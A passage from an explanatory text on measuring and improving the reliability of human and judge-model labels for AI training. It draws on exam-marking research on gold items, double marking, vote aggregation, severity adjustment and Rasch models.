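Using a reward model to find candidate gold items is cheaper. Liu, Cai and colleagues rank pairs by how far the model's predicted preference is from 50%, take the most certain ones and suggest that experts then filter them. On most of their six datasets, the model matched the recorded label for more than 90% of the tenth of pairs it was most certain about. They recommend using a few dozen to a hundred gold items, because annotators can more easily game a small set. If everyone sees the same five, for example, annotators who compare notes can soon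 identify them.

Reward models have biases, though, and these can produce high-confidence preferences. If a model has learned to favour lists, many of its highest-confidence pairs may be ones where the preferred response just has more structure. Annotators who judge the content would then fail the check. The experts who filter the pairs therefore need to look for such cases, and they could balance the set so that the shorter or plainer response wins about half the time.

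The correct answer to a gold pair can be certain without being obvious. Altered dates, which can be used to test applicants, would also work here if experts confirm that the error determines which response is better. The two responses should be worded differently, because a pair that differed only in one number would look like a test.

Alternatively, a project can keep contested pairs and score annotators by how the expert votes split. Suppose a large panel splits 95 to 5 on ten gold pairs and 60 to 40 on another ten. A careful annotator will side with the minority on 4.5 pairs on average, so a rule that requires 16 matches out of 20 would fail this person about half the time. The project could instead weight each pair by the majority's lead, which is 0.9 on the clear pairs and 0.2 on the contested ones. Annotators gain that weight when they side with the majority and lose it when they side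 with the minority. Over the 20 pairs, the careful annotator would average 8.5 points and a guesser would average zero.

The weighting penalizes annotators only slightly for disagreeing with the panel on a contested pair, but the contested pairs contribute just 0.4 of the 8.5 points, so they hardly help to identify guessers. The weighting is also less fair when the panel is less varied, because experts who share a taste will vote almost unanimously on pairs where the public would split. Showing annotators some of their own pairs again avoids this problem, because it requires no expert answer.

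Gold items don't work when people judge answers to their own questions, as when a chatbot shows a user two responses and asks which is better. The company doesn't choose the prompt, so it has no answer prepared. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) suggest generating the two responses with models of unequal strength. If attentive users prefer the stronger model's response 70% of the time, someone who clicks at random will choose it 50% of the time, and someone who pays attention to half of the comparisons will choose it 60% of the time. With enough past comparisons from each user, the company can estimate how attentive they are and discard labels from the least attentive.

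In its main form, the method assumes that the stronger model would win equally often with every attentive user. A user who chooses that model 60% of the time might be half attentive, or fully attentive but asking questions on which the two models are closer in quality. Cai and Li suggest grouping similar users or taking their prompts into account. Even then, someone who reads every response and prefers the weaker model's style would look careless.

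## Double marking and repeated labels

Seeding shows a board which examiners need help, but most answers still get a mark from only one person. In double marking, two examiners mark the same work independently and the board combines their marks. AI developers do something similar when they ask several annotators to judge the same pair of responses. According to Ofqual's *Review of Double Marking Research* (2014), some other countries double mark routinely, but none of the boards that offered England's GCSEs and A levels did.

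### What a second marker adds

Let $r$ be the correlation between the marks of two examiners who work independently. It estimates the share of the variation in one examiner's marks that other examiners would reproduce. Averaging the marks of $k$ examiners keeps that share and divides the rest, $1-r$, by $k$. The reliability of the average is therefore

$$\rho_k = \frac{r}{r + (1-r)/k} = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

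This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which also gave the reliability of a judge model's repeated verdicts on a rubric criterion.

Nagl describes a 1968 study in which 17 law professors in the United States each marked one set of essays, with no scoring guide to follow. One professor's grades alone had a reliability of 0.58, and the average of all 17 reached 0.96. Starting from 0.58, the formula gives:

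| Professors | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability of the average | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

The match at 17 is weaker confirmation than it looks, because researchers normally calculate a panel's reliability from the same variances as a single grader's. The table is more useful for planning, since it shows that a second professor raises reliability by 0.15, a third by 0.07 and a fourth by 0.04.

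### Sixty years of double marking studies

Brooks traces the idea to a 1949 study by Wiseman, who had teams of four examiners mark compositions from the 11-plus, the exam that selected children for grammar schools. Each examiner gave one quick mark for general impression, and Wiseman claimed that four such markings took no longer than one detailed marking. He chose examiners who were consistent when they re-marked the same work, but he didn't want them to agree closely with each other. He thought different viewpoints gave a truer picture of a composition.

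Wiseman reported reliabilities of up to 0.946. Under the formula, four examiners can reach that figure only if their individual marks correlate at 0.81, which is high for essays. Later researchers questioned whether he had measured agreement between examiners or only the consistency of the same examiners over time.

A team's marks can agree closely with its own re-marking but poorly with another team's marks. Suppose 10% of the variation in marks comes from the quality of the essays, 80% from each examiner's fixed personal reaction to particular essays, and 10% from momentary slips. If the same four examiners marked the essays again, their new totals would correlate with the old ones at 0.92. A different team's totals would correlate with them at only 0.31. In 1967 Cox called multiple marking "merely a device for getting the same mark every time". Pilliner replied in 1969 that this is true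 only when examiners are consistent with themselves but agree poorly with each other, as in this example. Cox's objection still applies to judge models, because averaging five verdicts from one model reduces the effect of its slips but not of its fixed reactions.

In a study Head published in 1966, four biology teachers each marked the same 290 essay answers. Their marks correlated at 0.64 on average. When Head averaged the marks of each possible pair of teachers, the correlation between pairs rose to 0.84. The formula predicts only 0.78 for two pairs with no teacher in common. Four teachers make six pairs, and in 12 of the 15 possible comparisons between pairs, one teacher belongs to both, so that teacher's errors count as agreement. If Head used all 15 comparisons, the formula would predict about 0.87, so overlap probably inflated his figure, and 0.78 is a safer estimate.

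Lucas, whose six examiners rarely agreed on biology essays, compared awards based on marks from one, two, three and four examiners. Adding a second examiner improved reliability the most. Adding a third and a fourth brought smaller but statistically significant gains.

Wood and Quinn extended the work to English in 1976, when ten examiners marked 100 essays. Even the least consistent of the 45 pairs was more consistent than the best individual examiner. Averaged marks bunch towards the middle because two examiners seldom both give an extreme mark, but they still separated candidates better than single marks did.

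Double marking has produced much smaller gains in more recent studies. *An Investigation of Targeted Double Marking for GCSE and GCE* (Fearnley, 2005) compared single and paired marks with a senior examiner's marks on 100 scripts each in English and business studies. Marks from random pairs were slightly closer to the senior examiner's on average, but pairing significantly helped at most a quarter of the examiners. Ofqual describes an analysis by Black of 512,224 marks from live marking in six subjects, including English and geography. Double marking improved reliability only slightly and would barely have changed candidates' chances of getting the right grade.

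One reason may be that modern exams are already marked more reliably, so a second examiner adds less. If marking has a reliability of 0.95, a second examiner raises it only to 0.97. Comparing marks with a senior examiner's also understates the benefit. Suppose every examiner, including the senior one, typically errs by 3 marks, independently of the others. Averaging two examiners' marks cuts the typical error from 3 marks to 2.1, a fall of 29%. But the typical difference from the senior examiner's mark falls only from 4.2 to 3.7, or 13%, because it still includes the senior examiner's error.

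### Targeting the extra marks

Double marking every script would require twice as many examiners, and boards already struggle to recruit enough. Ofqual concluded that better question papers and mark schemes would improve reliability more and cost much less.

Boards could instead use on-screen marking by question to double mark only the questions that need it. Brooks points out that GCSE mathematics would gain little, but that nobody knows which papers would gain enough to justify the expense. Subjects such as English are the most likely candidates, but their examiners are often the hardest to find.

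Pairing particular examiners looks less promising. Wood and Quinn found that pairing a harsh examiner with a lenient one, which should balance their marks, was hardly more consistent than pairing at random. When Fearnley chose pairs by examiners' past performance, fewer examiners benefited than with random pairing. Boards can correct steady harshness without a second examiner anyway. Double marking is best at reducing erratic errors, which are hard to predict.

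The money might also be better spent on a longer exam. Suppose half of the variation in essay marks comes from candidates' ability, a quarter from how well the question suits them, and a quarter from marking error. One essay marked once then measures ability with a reliability of 0.50. A second examiner raises this to 0.57, but a second essay, marked once by someone else, raises it to 0.67 because it also reduces the effect of how well any one question suits a candidate. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, recommends the same kind of calculation for choosing how many items and raters an AI evaluation needs.

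### One expert or several novices

English boards treat the principal examiner's mark as more accurate than an assistant's, whereas Wiseman defined the true mark as the average mark from an infinite number of examiners. A researcher in Cambridge compared the two ideas without assuming that either was right. Using 10,786 seeds from 724 exam papers, he checked which kind of mark better predicted candidates' results in their other exams.

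The average mark of all the assistant examiners predicted those results slightly better than the definitive mark did. In science and mathematics, the correlation was 0.793 for the average and 0.788 for the definitive mark. In other subjects, excluding modern languages, the figures were 0.771 and 0.744. One assistant's mark predicted the results clearly less well than the definitive mark, two assistants' average mark almost as well, and three assistants' average mark better, so a principal examiner's mark was as predictive as the average of between two and three assistants' marks.

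Results in other exams are an imperfect test, because assistants may give more weight to general signs of ability, such as fluent writing, and less to knowledge of the subject. Still, the pattern appeared over hundreds of papers, so boards have reason to reconsider a definitive mark when many assistants independently disagree with it, and AI projects have reason to test whether one expensive expert is better than three cheaper annotators.

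### Why the second marker should not see the first mark

The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that examiners make independent errors. In another Cambridge experiment, experienced examiners re-marked GCSE English scripts worth 40 marks. Their marks differed from the originals by an average of 5.6 when they couldn't see the original marks and comments, and by 1.8 when they could.

The correlation between the two sets of marks rose from 0.66 to 0.93. The formula would put the reliability of the average at 0.79 and 0.97 respectively, but the second figure is meaningless if the later examiner was mostly repeating the earlier one's marks. Fearnley found the same problem in double marking itself. When second examiners saw the first examiner's marks, the gain from pairing halved in English and disappeared in business studies.

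Seeing the first examiner's comments can also help, for example by drawing attention to a point the second examiner would have missed. But the second mark is then a check on the first rather than a separate opinion. According to Nagl, the new US bar exam, NextGen, requires independent double grading, while German constitutional law allows the second examiner to see the first grade. An AI project that wants independent labels should hide other annotators' choices and any verdict suggested by a judge model.

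### Settling differences

After two examiners have marked independently, someone has to turn their marks into one. If each examiner's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of three marks, the main rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Standard deviation of the error | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Use one mark | 3.0 | 0 |
| Average two marks | 2.1 | 0 |
| Take the higher of two marks | 2.5 | 1.7 too generous |
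| Average three marks | 1.7 | 0 |
| Average the closest two of three marks | 2.4 | 0 |

If an exam board gives every candidate the higher of their two marks, it will set higher grade boundaries to compensate. The candidates who gain will then be those whose answers examiners disagree about.

Averaging the closest two of three marks is worse than averaging two marks and never getting a third. Two examiners will often make similar errors in the same direction by chance, and the rule then discards the mark that would have corrected them. The rule makes more sense when one mark is likely to reflect a large mistake, such as a missed page. Nvidia's HelpSteer3 project used a version of it, keeping the three closest of up to five scores.

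A board can also let a senior examiner decide. If one senior mark is as accurate as the average of two or three assistants' marks, a fresh mark from a senior has an error of 1.7 to 2.1 marks, which is at best slightly more accurate than the average of the two marks it replaces. A senior helps more by rereading the answer with both marks and the reasons for them. The further apart two marks are, the more likely that one examiner saw something the other missed, and averaging a 4 and a 12 does not show which examiner that was.

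Resolving differences between two marks takes a lot of senior examiners' time in subjects where examiners often disagree. In the Cambridge experiment, the principal examiner stepped in when two marks differed by more than a tenth of the maximum. This happened for 45% of English scripts re-marked without sight of the original marks, but only 4% of scripts in Classical Greek. Ofqual mentions an improvement that takes less work. Cresswell showed in 1983 that adding two examiners' marks rarely gives the most reliable total, and he proposed weighting them instead.

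### Several labels for one pair

Annotators who choose between two responses can settle differences by majority vote. If three annotators are each right with probability $q$ and make independent errors, their majority is right with probability

$$q^3 + 3q^2(1-q)$$

At 84% accuracy, which was the estimate from typical agreement rates, the majority is right 93% of the time. Five annotators reach 97%.

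Three labels cost three times as much as one, but a project can get the same majority verdicts for less by asking two annotators first and a third only if they disagree. When the first two agree, a third vote can't change the result. They agree on 73% of pairs, so the average falls from 3 labels per pair to 2.27.

*What's Mine becomes Yours* (2024) tested a more elaborate version of double marking on paraphrases in news interviews. The researchers had 20 or 21 labels for each item and simulated different ways of collecting them. Adding annotators until enough of them agreed gave a better balance of cost and performance than using the same number for every item. Most items needed three annotators, difficult ones needed up to 15, and the average was about 6.8.

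Repeated labels don't correct errors that most annotators share. They also don't help on pairs where each annotator is effectively choosing at random, because the majority choice is then random too.

### More labels or more pairs

A developer who can afford 3,000 labels could label 3,000 pairs once or 1,000 pairs three times. If errors are random, $n$ labels with accuracy $q$ are worth about $n(2q-1)^2$ perfect labels, by the same reasoning used for flipped labels. The 3,000 single labels are therefore worth about 1,390 perfect ones, and the 1,000 majority verdicts only about 740. Repeating labels is better if producing a new pair costs more than about 2.3 times as much as a single label, as it might when an expert has to write the prompt.

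Recent studies also favour spreading the labelling budget over more items. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, proved that a developer who wants to know which of two classifiers is more accurate should buy one label per item for more items, rather than several labels per item for fewer. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating documents once each gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice.

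*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) measured how well earlier votes on an item predict later ones in three collections of labelled conversations. The second additional vote improved predictions only about a third as much as the first, similar to what Lucas found with examiners. In simulations with 15 combinations of data and budget, spreading the labels over more items did better in all 15, and significantly better in 14.

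Other researchers reached the opposite conclusion because they wanted to capture disagreement as well as the majority view. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, for a fixed total number of ratings, comparisons between two AI models can be more reproducible with fewer items and as many as 100 ratings on each. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2026) found that reliable comparisons that accounted for disagreement often needed no more than 1,000 ratings in total, but almost always more than ten per item. The best balance between the number of items and the ratings on each depended on the measure, and measures that use the full spread of opinion needed the most ratings per item.

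Adding more pairs also helps little if their labels are poor. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a reward model project in which people and AI curated the preference data together. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs to the initial set barely improved the model, while 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. These experiments tested curation rather than repeated labelling, but they show that the advantage of more pairs depends on labelling errors being random.

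*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) compared good labels at $1 each with weaker ones at 10 cents. On five tasks with two possible answers, buying only weak labels worked best for budgets up to $64, a mixture worked best from $256 up to $1,024, and buying only good labels worked best above that. Even for a single task, then, a developer's choice between experts and novices depends on the budget.

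### Weighting annotators by reliability

A simple majority gives a careless annotator the same vote as a careful one. Suppose three annotators make independent errors and are right 90%, 70% and 60% of the time. Their majority is right 83% of the time, so the project would do better to use the first annotator alone. The best weight for each vote is the natural logarithm of $q/(1-q)$, where $q$ is the annotator's accuracy. The weights here are 2.2, 0.8 and 0.4, so the first annotator outvotes the other two together.

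Without an answer key, a project has to estimate these accuracies from the votes. Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), a method Huang and colleagues published in July 2026, starts with estimates of the true verdict on each pair. It measures how often each annotator matches them, uses those rates to improve the estimates, and repeats these two steps until the results settle. For each annotator it estimates separate error rates for wins, losses and ties, so it can allow for someone who calls ties too often.

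RGPO then discards pairs that it considers ties and gives the others more weight in training when reliable annotators agree. The weight is

$$\tilde{s} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tanh\frac{1-H}{\lambda} + 1\right)$$

where $H$ is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1 for an even split, and $\lambda$ controls how quickly the weight rises with agreement. By this formula, even an evenly split pair keeps a weight of one half, so the method softens the influence of contested pairs without removing it.

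On MultiPref, the share of pairs treated as ties rose from 12% to 29%. Huang and colleagues used DPO to train a model with 8 billion parameters on the remaining pairs, then compared its responses with those of a stronger model. RGPO raised the model's length-adjusted win rate from 35.6% to 38.3%. The win rate was 35.8% without the reliability estimates and 37.5% without the training weights, so most of the gain came from choosing better labels. Results for other models and training methods ranged from large gains to small losses. One of the two datasets lacked annotator identities, so the team treated each position in the list of annotations as one annotator.

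*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each comparison a weight $w$, the probability that the recorded label matches the true preference. At a weight of 1, training treats the label as certainly correct, and at ½ the comparison has no effect. Below ½, training pushes the model towards the response that the annotator rejected. This could correct a label entered the wrong way round, but it could also reverse one that accurately records an unusual opinion.

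RGPO has the same kind of weakness as hiring by agreement. It measures an annotator's reliability by agreement with a consensus that the annotators produce, so it tends to favour people who share the majority's taste over equally careful readers who don't. Showing annotators the same item twice, or including gold pairs in which one response contains a clear error, would help to distinguish careless annotators from careful ones with minority tastes.

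### When to keep a split vote

A majority label does not show how close the vote was. Google Research's *Building better AI benchmarks* gives the example of two comments that most raters call toxic, one by a much larger majority than the other.

Developers can preserve a split vote by training on each vote separately. With three votes for response A and two for response B, the Bradley–Terry model fits best when A's reward is higher than B's by ln(3/2), or about 0.4. Replacing all five votes with the majority label would make the gap as wide as training allows.

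How a developer should handle disagreement between annotators depends on its cause. If three out of five prefer a brief explanation and two prefer a detailed one, the split is useful information about users and worth keeping. If only two out of five notice a wrong date, the developer should correct the label instead of recording a 60% preference for the error.

Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels*, make a similar distinction for testing classifiers. When each rater's judgment is valid, they recommend scoring the classifier against one rater at a time and averaging the results, because scoring it against a panel's majority can bias the estimate. They recommend the same for questions with a right answer if mistakes on obvious cases matter more than mistakes on borderline ones. When a right answer exists and every mistake is equally harmful, evaluators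 should find out the answer if they can, as doctors do when they use a biopsy to confirm whether a tumour was present.

A few votes are weak evidence of how the public would split on one pair of responses. If people are evenly divided, five randomly chosen annotators will still be unanimous one time in 16. Evaluations that measure the split on each pair therefore need many votes per pair. A reward model can learn from fewer votes per pair because it combines votes from many similar pairs, provided the annotators are as varied as the people who will use the AI.

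## Correcting for harsh, lenient and drifting markers

If an examiner is consistently three marks too harsh, the exam board can estimate the error from a sample of their marking and add three marks to everything they have marked. This is cheaper than paying a second marker.

### Adjusting a whole batch of marks

Boards make such adjustments when they moderate coursework that teachers have marked. *A Review of Literature on Marking Reliability Research* (Tisi, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2013) describes the process. Schools with 10 or fewer candidates send in everyone's work, and larger schools send work from 10 to 20 candidates. A moderator re-marks this sample. If the moderator's marks differ from the teacher's by no more than 6% of the maximum mark (3.6 marks on a 60-mark project), the teacher's marks stand. Otherwise the board can adjust the marks of every candidate at the school or ask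 for a complete re-mark.

The board can adjust marks more in one part of the range than in another. If the teacher was generous mainly to the best candidates, the board might take six marks off the top projects and two off the weakest. It must still keep the candidates in the teacher's order. In a school with 100 candidates, at least 80 can lose marks even though no moderator has read their work.

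A lot therefore depends on one moderator. Tisi and colleagues cite a 1992 study of four GCSE and A level components, in which Taylor found that between 15% and 40% of candidates would have received a different grade with a different moderator. Moderators see the teacher's marks, so they probably disagree with the teacher less than they would if they marked blind.

Boards treat examiners who mark on paper in much the same way. A senior examiner re-marks 15 of each examiner's scripts, and another 10 if the first batch is outside tolerance or shows a steady bias. The board then accepts the examiner's marks, adjusts them all, or has some or all of the scripts marked again. Tisi and colleagues conclude that seeding removes the need for such adjustments in on-screen marking.

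### Why an adjustment can make marks worse

Suppose a senior examiner re-marks five scripts from each of two examiners. Both examiners are three marks too harsh on average, so the board adds three marks to all their scripts. The table shows the senior examiner's mark minus the original mark for each script, so a negative number means the original mark was too high.

| | Script 1 | Script 2 | Script 3 | Script 4 | Script 5 | Average distance |
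|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady examiner, before | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |
| Steady examiner, after | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Erratic examiner, before | 9 | −3 | 8 | −4 | 5 | 5.8 |
| Erratic examiner, after | 6 | −6 | 5 | −7 | 2 | 5.2 |

The adjustment almost eliminates the steady examiner's errors, but it hardly helps the erratic examiner's five candidates. Two of them end up further from the senior mark than before.

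If an examiner's severity is $s$ marks, and the remaining differences follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, adding $s$ marks moves this share of candidates the wrong way:

$$P(\text{further away}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{s}{2\sigma}\right)$$

For an examiner who is three marks too harsh, the share is 7% when $\sigma$ is one mark and 40% when it is six.

Real adjustments have sometimes been close to the second case. Meadows and Billington describe a 1977 study in which Murphy compared adjusted marks in eight subjects with senior examiners' marks. Adjustment moved most candidates' marks closer to the senior examiner's mark, but in three English exams it moved 38% to 44% of marks further away. By the formula, that would happen if examiners' inconsistency was about 1.6 to 3.3 times their severity. Murphy also suspected that some adjustments were the wrong size or in the wrong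 direction.

The board then made a rule that it would adjust an examiner's marks only if this brought at least 75% of the re-marked sample closer to the senior marks. In 1996 Newton found that adjustment still failed for about a third of candidates. One likely reason is that the board calculated and tested each adjustment on the same scripts, which makes any adjustment look better than it is.

Even perfect estimates of severity might not improve marks much. Longford found in 1993 that examiners' inconsistency contributed far more than their severity to the error in scores on American Advanced Placement exams in biology and studio art. Adjustment can also penalise the best candidates. An essay that would get full marks from even the strictest examiner loses marks if it goes to a lenient one whose whole batch the board marks down.

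A developer who subtracts each annotator's average rating from that annotator's ratings runs the same risks. The developer may also raise scores that deserved to be low, because an annotator who happened to receive poor responses will look harsh.

### Four patterns in a marker's scores

Severity is the easiest pattern to correct. Suppose three responses deserve 2, 4 and 6 on a seven-point scale, and a severe marker gives them 1, 3 and 5. Adding one point to each score corrects all three.

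A marker with central tendency avoids the ends of the scale and gives the same responses 3, 4 and 5. The average is still 4, so checking averages doesn't detect the problem, and adding or subtracting a constant doesn't correct it. The developer has to spread the scores out. Other markers use the extremes too much.

Halo occurs when one impression of a response influences a marker's scores for several separate qualities. A marker who finds an explanation charming may also score it high for accuracy without checking the facts. The qualities themselves are often correlated, so a high correlation between the scores isn't enough to show halo. Researchers look for correlation that remains after they account for how good each response is overall.

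Drift is a change in a marker's standard over time, and the evidence conflicts on how common it is. Lunz and O'Neil found in 1997 that most judges in one exam kept their own level of leniency for ten years, even though they retrained before each session. In a study published in 2000, Congdon and McQueen followed 16 markers of school writing for seven days and found that ten were significantly more or less severe on the last day than on the first. Feedback can itself cause drift. In exams that Pinot de Moira studied in 1999, late checks sometimes showed that a lenient examiner had become severe, possibly by overreacting to the earlier checks. If a board tells examiners that they are too lenient and also lowers the marks they give afterwards, it may correct the same fault twice.

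Drift limits how long an estimate of severity stays useful. In a 1996 study of the Test of Written English, an English exam for non-native speakers, Myford, Marr and Linacre measured markers' severity at two sittings a month apart. The two sets of estimates correlated at only 0.30. If the spread of severity is the same on both occasions and the correlation is $r$, subtracting last month's severity from this month's marks leaves $2(1-r)$ times the original variance in severity. At a correlation of 0.30, that is 1.4 times, so the old correction would make marking less fair than no correction. It helps only if the correlation is above 0.5. Myford and colleagues decided that adjusting for severity was hard to defend.

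### The many-facet Rasch model

To correct for severity without penalising markers who received poor work, a developer has to estimate the quality of the responses and the severity of the markers together. The usual tool is the many-facet Rasch model, a relative of the item response theory described earlier. It treats everything that influences a score (the response, the criterion and the marker) as a separate "facet". For response $n$, criterion $i$ and marker $j$, the model gives the log-odds of a score of $k$ rather than the score just below it:

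$$\log\frac{P(k)}{P(k-1)} = \theta_n - \delta_i - \rho_j - \tau_k$$

Here $\theta_n$ is the quality of the response, $\delta_i$ is the difficulty of scoring well on the criterion, $\rho_j$ is the marker's severity, and $\tau_k$ is the threshold for moving up to score $k$. A version with separate thresholds for each marker can also represent central tendency, because a marker whose thresholds are far apart gives mostly middle scores.

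Suppose two markers score an explanation of the tides for clarity as 1 (poor), 2 (fair) or 3 (good). The explanation's quality is 1, the criterion's difficulty is 0, and the thresholds are −1 for moving from 1 to 2 and +1 for moving from 2 to 3. For the first marker, whose severity is 0, the log-odds of a 2 rather than a 1 are 1 − 0 − 0 − (−1) = 2, and the log-odds of a 3 rather than a 2 are 1 − 0 − 0 − 1 = 0. The second marker has a severity of 1, which lowers both log-odds by 1.

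| | First marker (severity 0) | Second marker (severity 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a 1 | 6% | 21% |
| Chance of a 2 | 47% | 58% |
| Chance of a 3 | 47% | 21% |
| Average score | 2.4 | 2.0 |

Working back from scores to quality, an average score of 2 suggests a quality of 0 if it came from the first marker and 1 if it came from the second. The correction also shrinks near the top of the scale, whereas adding or subtracting a fixed number of marks would change every score equally. A response with a quality of 5 would average 2.98 from the first marker and 2.95 from the second, so the model takes almost nothing off an excellent response when the marker was lenient.

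The model can separate quality from severity only if the markers' work overlaps. Suppose the first marker scores only chatbot A's responses and gives an average of 2.4, while the second scores only chatbot B's and gives an average of 2.0. Chatbot B may be worse, or the second marker may be harsher. If we add one to both the estimated quality of every chatbot B response and the second marker's estimated severity, every prediction stays the same, so more data of this kind can't show which explanation is right.

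If two markers score some of the same responses, the difference between their scores on those responses shows how much harsher one marker is than the other. The overlap can also be indirect, as when a third marker shares some responses with the first and others with the second. Random allocation also helps, because two markers with large random samples should receive work of about the same quality.

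In the 1980s, Braun ran a trial during live marking in the United States. Every marker scored the same small random set of photocopied scripts alongside their normal work, and Braun used the results to adjust everyone's marks. This made single marking more reliable and cost less than multiple marking. Some markers admitted treating the photocopies differently, a problem that hidden seeds avoid.

Even with good overlap, the model measures each marker's severity only relative to the other markers. If all of them give too much credit to answers that are confident but wrong, none will look lenient. The model also can't correct for inconsistency. It can flag a marker whose scores keep departing from the model's predictions, but somebody has to mark the work again.

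### A second look at OpenAI's summary ratings

In *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026) applied the model to ratings from OpenAI's early work on human feedback. Fifteen trained raters had scored summaries of news articles from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. The summaries came from 19 sources, called systems here. One was a set of summaries written by people, and another copied the first three sentences of each article.

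For the 371 summaries that at least two raters had scored, weighted kappa was 0.31 for coherence, 0.47 for overall quality, 0.48 for coverage and 0.50 for accuracy. These values understate the raters' agreement, because most scores were near the top of the scale, which lowers kappa. On accuracy, for example, the raters gave identical scores 68.5% of the time, though they were more than one point apart 22.6% of the time.

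By the model's estimates, three raters were consistently lenient and three were mostly severe. One of the severe raters, Rater 10, also kept to the middle of the scale much more than the others. Tracking agreement alone would show that Rater 10 often disagreed with colleagues but not why, so the estimates help in deciding what retraining a rater needs.

The correction also changed the ranking of the systems. By average score, T5, which had learned from example summaries, ranked highest among the trained models, followed by another model trained on examples and then one trained with human feedback. After the correction, two models trained with human feedback ranked first and second, ahead of T5 and the summaries written by people. If the corrected ranking is right, a developer who relied on raw averages would have underestimated the training method that the ratings were meant to test.

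This ranking has a problem, because Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a separate Rasch model for each system, and a Rasch model has no natural zero. The software has to choose one, for example by setting the raters' average severity to zero. Suppose system X has a true quality of 2.0 and raters with severities of 0 and 2, while system Y has a true quality of 1.5 and raters with severities of −1 and 1. If each model sets its own raters' average to zero, the severities of X's raters become −1 and 1, and X's quality drops by the same amount, to 1.0. Y's raters already average zero, so its quality stays at 1.5 and it appears better than X. Each model correctly measures the difference between its own two raters, but neither shows that X's pair was harsher than Y's.

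The separate scales would match if every system had the same raters in the same proportions and each rater's severity stayed constant. In that case, a harsh rater would lower every system's average by about the same amount, and correcting for severity should hardly change the ranking. The data seem to meet these conditions only partly. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they judged, but there are only 6,312 ratings for 639 articles, about half the number needed to rate every summary once. Many raters' estimated severity also varied from system to system, partly because some of the estimates came from few ratings.

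Some of the change in ranking was not due to the raters. When Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a simpler statistical model with no rater terms, one human-feedback model still moved up from third to second. Statistical models of this kind stretch the ends of the scale, so the difference between averages of 6.4 and 6.6 counts for more than the same difference in the middle. With so many scores of 7, that stretching could matter a lot.

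Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish tried a joint model with an extra term for each system, but couldn't estimate it. This is probably the overlap problem again. Each summary comes from only one system, so raising a system's term by one and lowering the quality of all its summaries by one leaves every prediction unchanged. It should be possible to fit one model to all the summaries without a system term, then average the estimated quality of each system's summaries. Another option is to give each rater the same severity in every model. Until someone does one of these, the new ranking is a reason to distrust the raw averages but not good evidence that the human-feedback models were best. They call the analysis a proof of concept.

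In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated AI benchmark results under 18,000 conditions. They found that the faster ways of fitting such models can rank AI systems unreliably when there are few systems to compare.

### Biases that cancel in a comparison

Severity matters much less when one annotator compares two responses. A lenient annotator might score them 7 and 5 and a harsh one 5 and 3, but both prefer the first. In the notation of the Rasch model, the annotator's severity appears on both sides and cancels:

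$$(\theta_A - \rho) - (\theta_B - \rho) = \theta_A - \theta_B$$

This holds only if the same annotator judges both responses. If a project collects separate ratings and later turns them into preferences, a response can win because its annotator was more generous. A very lenient annotator may also give both responses the top score, which leaves no preference between them. Central tendency doesn't cancel either. On a scale from "much better" to "much worse", a cautious annotator who always chooses "slightly better" makes every gap look small.

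A bias that treats the two responses differently stays in the result. Let $\beta$ be an annotator's leaning towards whichever response comes first, and let $\lambda$ be the bonus for each extra 100 words. If A comes first and $L$ is length in hundreds of words, then

$$\log\frac{P(A \text{ wins})}{P(B \text{ wins})} = \theta_A - \theta_B + \beta + \lambda(L_A - L_B)$$

Suppose A is better by 0.3, $\beta$ is 0.4 and the responses are equally long. A wins 67% of the time when it comes first and 48% when it comes second. The log-odds are 0.7 and −0.1, which average to the true 0.3, so showing each pair in both orders lets us remove the position bias.

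Length bias is harder to remove, because swapping the order of two responses doesn't change which one is longer. Collecting more comparisons doesn't remove it either. When annotators judge the same pairs, their judgments can reveal how much they differ in favouring length, but not the bias they all share. To measure that shared bias, a developer needs outside evidence about quality, such as rewritten responses that differ only in length or gold pairs in which the shorter response is known to be better.

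### Judge models as markers

Researchers can study a judge model's severity more thoroughly than an examiner's, because a model can score every piece of work several times. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, August 2026) reports such an audit. Twelve judge models from four developers each scored 977 essays three times, all of them practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam. Eleven of the models also scored 1,400 English-language essays. Including extra tests, the audit took about 110,000 model calls and cost about $460.

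ENEM essays receive a score from 0 to 1,000. On average, the most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, scored essays 30 points above the human score, and the harshest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored them 189 points below it. Yet every judge's correlation with the human scores was between 0.47 and 0.56. A constant difference doesn't affect correlation, so a developer who chose a judge by its correlation could easily pick one that was 100 points harsher than another without noticing.

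The human scores came from websites that correct practice essays, and nobody recorded who gave them, so the zero point is uncertain. That doesn't affect the 219-point spread, because all the judges scored the same essays. The English essays offer a better human comparison because two trained markers had scored each one. The two markers' averages differed by at most 1% of the score range, while the gap between the harshest and most lenient judge was 15% to 33%. Eleven judges will have a wider gap than two markers, but on a measure that allows for this, severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much among the judges as between the markers.

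A judge's severity can vary with the wording of its instructions and the quality of the essay, so a developer can't look up one fixed value for it. Rewording the Portuguese instructions left the judges in nearly the same order from lenient to harsh, but rewording the English ones changed the order considerably. On two of the four sets of English essays, judges were harsher on good essays than on weak ones, and on another set they were harsher on weak ones. Adding a constant to a judge's scores can't correct for severity that varies with essay quality.

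New versions of a judge brought further changes:

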